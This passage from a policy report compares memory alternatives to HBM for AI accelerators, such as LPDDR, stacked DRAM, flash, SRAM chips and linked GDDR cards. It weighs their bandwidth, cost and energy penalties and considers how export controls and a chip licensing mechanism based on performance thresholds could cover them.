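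LPDDR is a better match for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Patel and Singh give the example of Mixtral, which has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token. At two bytes per parameter, an accelerator has to store 93 gigabytes but reads only 26 for each token. The Cadence design could generate up to 120 tokens per second for one user. The advantage shrinks with several users because their tokens need different weights.

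Huawei already makes an AI chip without HBM, if Epoch AI is right that the Ascend 950PR uses something close to LPDDR. In that case, half of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 would fall outside any rule based on HBM.

### Stacking DRAM on the logic

Designers can also put custom DRAM directly above or below the logic die. Ma and Patterson explain that this allows more connections than HBM has and shortens the distance data travels, so it can offer more bandwidth and use less energy per byte. The main drawback is that heat has less surface to escape from. Designers could run the logic more slowly to reduce the heat, which would have little effect on text generation but would slow training a lot.

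CXMT lacks the tools to make HBM and could pursue customized DRAM instead, according to a South Korean report cited in *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026). Chinese chip companies have made several sample chips and are working on projects with customers. Nobody knows yet whether the chips will match HBM in inference, what they will cost or how many will work. Qualcomm is developing a related design and claims it has six times HBM's bandwidth per watt (Shilov, 2026, *Qualcomm reveals HBC near-memory AI architecture, AI250 and AI350 accelerators*).

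Stacked DRAM avoids CoWoS but still needs advanced packaging. CXMT would need vias or very fine bonding to connect the dies. The US density threshold would cover such memory if a company sold it separately, but export rules on memory do little to restrict DRAM that CXMT makes and sells within China.

Flash memory could reduce the need for HBM without replacing it. Ma and Patterson describe high-bandwidth flash, in which a stack would hold 512 gigabytes and deliver 1,638 gigabytes per second. It could store a model's weights, but repeated writing wears flash out, so the constantly changing key-value cache would have to stay in DRAM.

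### Linking many weaker chips

Memory bandwidth adds up when several chips each hold part of a model. Eight cards, each with 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, could read the 70-gigabyte model in 4.9 milliseconds, enough for about 206 tokens per second.

The cards would also have to exchange results. A model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer requires 160 exchanges per token. If each takes 10 microseconds, the limit falls to about 155 tokens per second, and at 50 microseconds it falls to 78. Ma and Patterson argue that for generating text, the delay in these small messages matters more than how much data the links can carry.

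Training sends much more data. The corrections for 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them would take 11 seconds over one 100-gigabit network link, and about a third of a second over the direct links between H100s, which carry 450 gigabytes per second in each direction. Workstation cards lack these direct links. Developers can spread the traffic over many network links or exchange corrections less often, but the network then becomes a large part of the cost.

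### How much work could move?

| Option | Capacity and bandwidth | Main penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU with HBM4, for comparison | 288 GB, 22 TB/s | Scarce, expensive memory | GPUs with HBM do most frontier training |
| Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB, 150 TB/s | Thousands of chips for the largest models | Serving only |
| Cerebras wafer | 44 GB, 21,000 TB/s | About $450,000 in parts per system | Mainly serving, some training |
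| GDDR7 workstation card | 96 GB, 1.8 TB/s | 2.5 times HBM4's energy per bit | Serving; no known frontier training |
| LPDDR6 design | 576 GB, 3.1 TB/s | 1.7 times HBM4's energy per bit | None yet |
| Custom stacked DRAM | No confirmed figures | Heat, unknown yield | Samples |
| Eight linked GDDR7 cards | 768 GB, 14.4 TB/s | Delays between cards | Serving; no known frontier training |

SRAM could not replace much HBM. TrendForce's forecast for 2026 implies about 3.75 billion gigabytes of HBM. Replacing 1 per cent of that capacity would take 75 million Groq 3 chips or about 850,000 Cerebras wafers, and the wafers would use more than a fifth of 2025's leading-edge logic supply. SRAM chips would need less capacity than HBM because they serve more tokens from each gigabyte, but the gap in capacity is very large.

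Cerebras's contract with OpenAI covers 750 megawatts by 2028, enough for at most 30,000 of its current wafers. In 16-bit arithmetic, those wafers would match about 480,000 H100s, or 2 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's 2026 production. GPUs may also compete with Cerebras's chips for the fastest services. Yang reports in *Cerebras Rises More Than 10%* that OpenAI chose Nvidia GPUs over Cerebras for the "Ultrafast" mode of GPT-6.1 Sol.

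Reading prompts would be the easiest work to move to chips without HBM, and GDDR cards could take on some of it immediately. Wu and colleagues model an AI agent's session with 90,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. Since each token needs roughly the same number of operations, reading the input takes over nine-tenths of the arithmetic, unless the system can reuse earlier results.

Moving the rest would require new logic dies, because a die with HBM connections cannot use GDDR or LPDDR. A new design usually takes two to three years, so a company that lost its HBM supply at the end of 2026 could probably sell a replacement chip in volume around 2029, or earlier if it already had one in development. By then most inference could probably move to chips without HBM, though long conversations would cost considerably more to serve.

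Frontier training could also move to chips without HBM. If it behaves like prompt reading, the simulations suggest that each chip would be between a sixth and a third slower, which a rich developer could make up for with more chips. But nobody is known to have trained a frontier model on GDDR or LPDDR accelerators, and the chips would need fast links between them, which today's cheap cards lack. A withdrawal of HBM would therefore probably disrupt frontier training for two or three years and make it more expensive after that.

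These penalties are large compared with the overhead of a licensing mechanism, which in Petrie's design takes up half a per cent of an H100's transistors. Nvidia would therefore gain little by giving up HBM just to avoid the mechanism. A Chinese designer would have a stronger reason to give up HBM, but SRAM would suit it badly because China is also short of advanced logic. It would more likely use LPDDR or stacked DRAM.

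### Defining chips by performance

A government could require a licensing mechanism in every chip above a certain performance, whatever memory it used. BIS already sets its main accelerator control by performance, starting at a total processing performance of 4,800. This measure is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100 scores about 15,800, the Groq 3 about 9,800, the Tenstorrent card about 5,300 and the Cerebras wafer about 250,000, so the same threshold would cover all four.

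Arithmetic speed is a better basis for such a rule than memory bandwidth. The Groq 3 appears to meet both limits in the January 2026 policy on sales to China. Its SRAM bandwidth is more than 20 times the bandwidth limit, but that limit counts only DRAM.

A performance threshold misses weaker chips that are connected together, and lowering it to catch them would also cover gaming cards and eventually laptops. BIS's performance-density measure helps catch small, efficient dies, but measuring a single chip can't show how many a customer will connect.

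Memory makers could do little to enforce a performance rule on accelerators built without HBM. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also make GDDR and LPDDR, which go into game consoles, PCs and phones. A million accelerators with 18 LPDDR6 packages each would need 18 million packages, while phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year. An order of that size would not stand out, and the chip designer could place it through distributors.

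Packagers would lose part of their advantage too. They could still measure a large logic die, but many more companies can package one that has no HBM beside it. Starting in 2027, the US foundry rule sets higher transistor limits for packages without HBM. Those higher limits will become harder to justify as more accelerators use other memory. The foundry is best placed to apply a performance rule to such chips, because it makes the logic die and can require the designer to explain what the die does.
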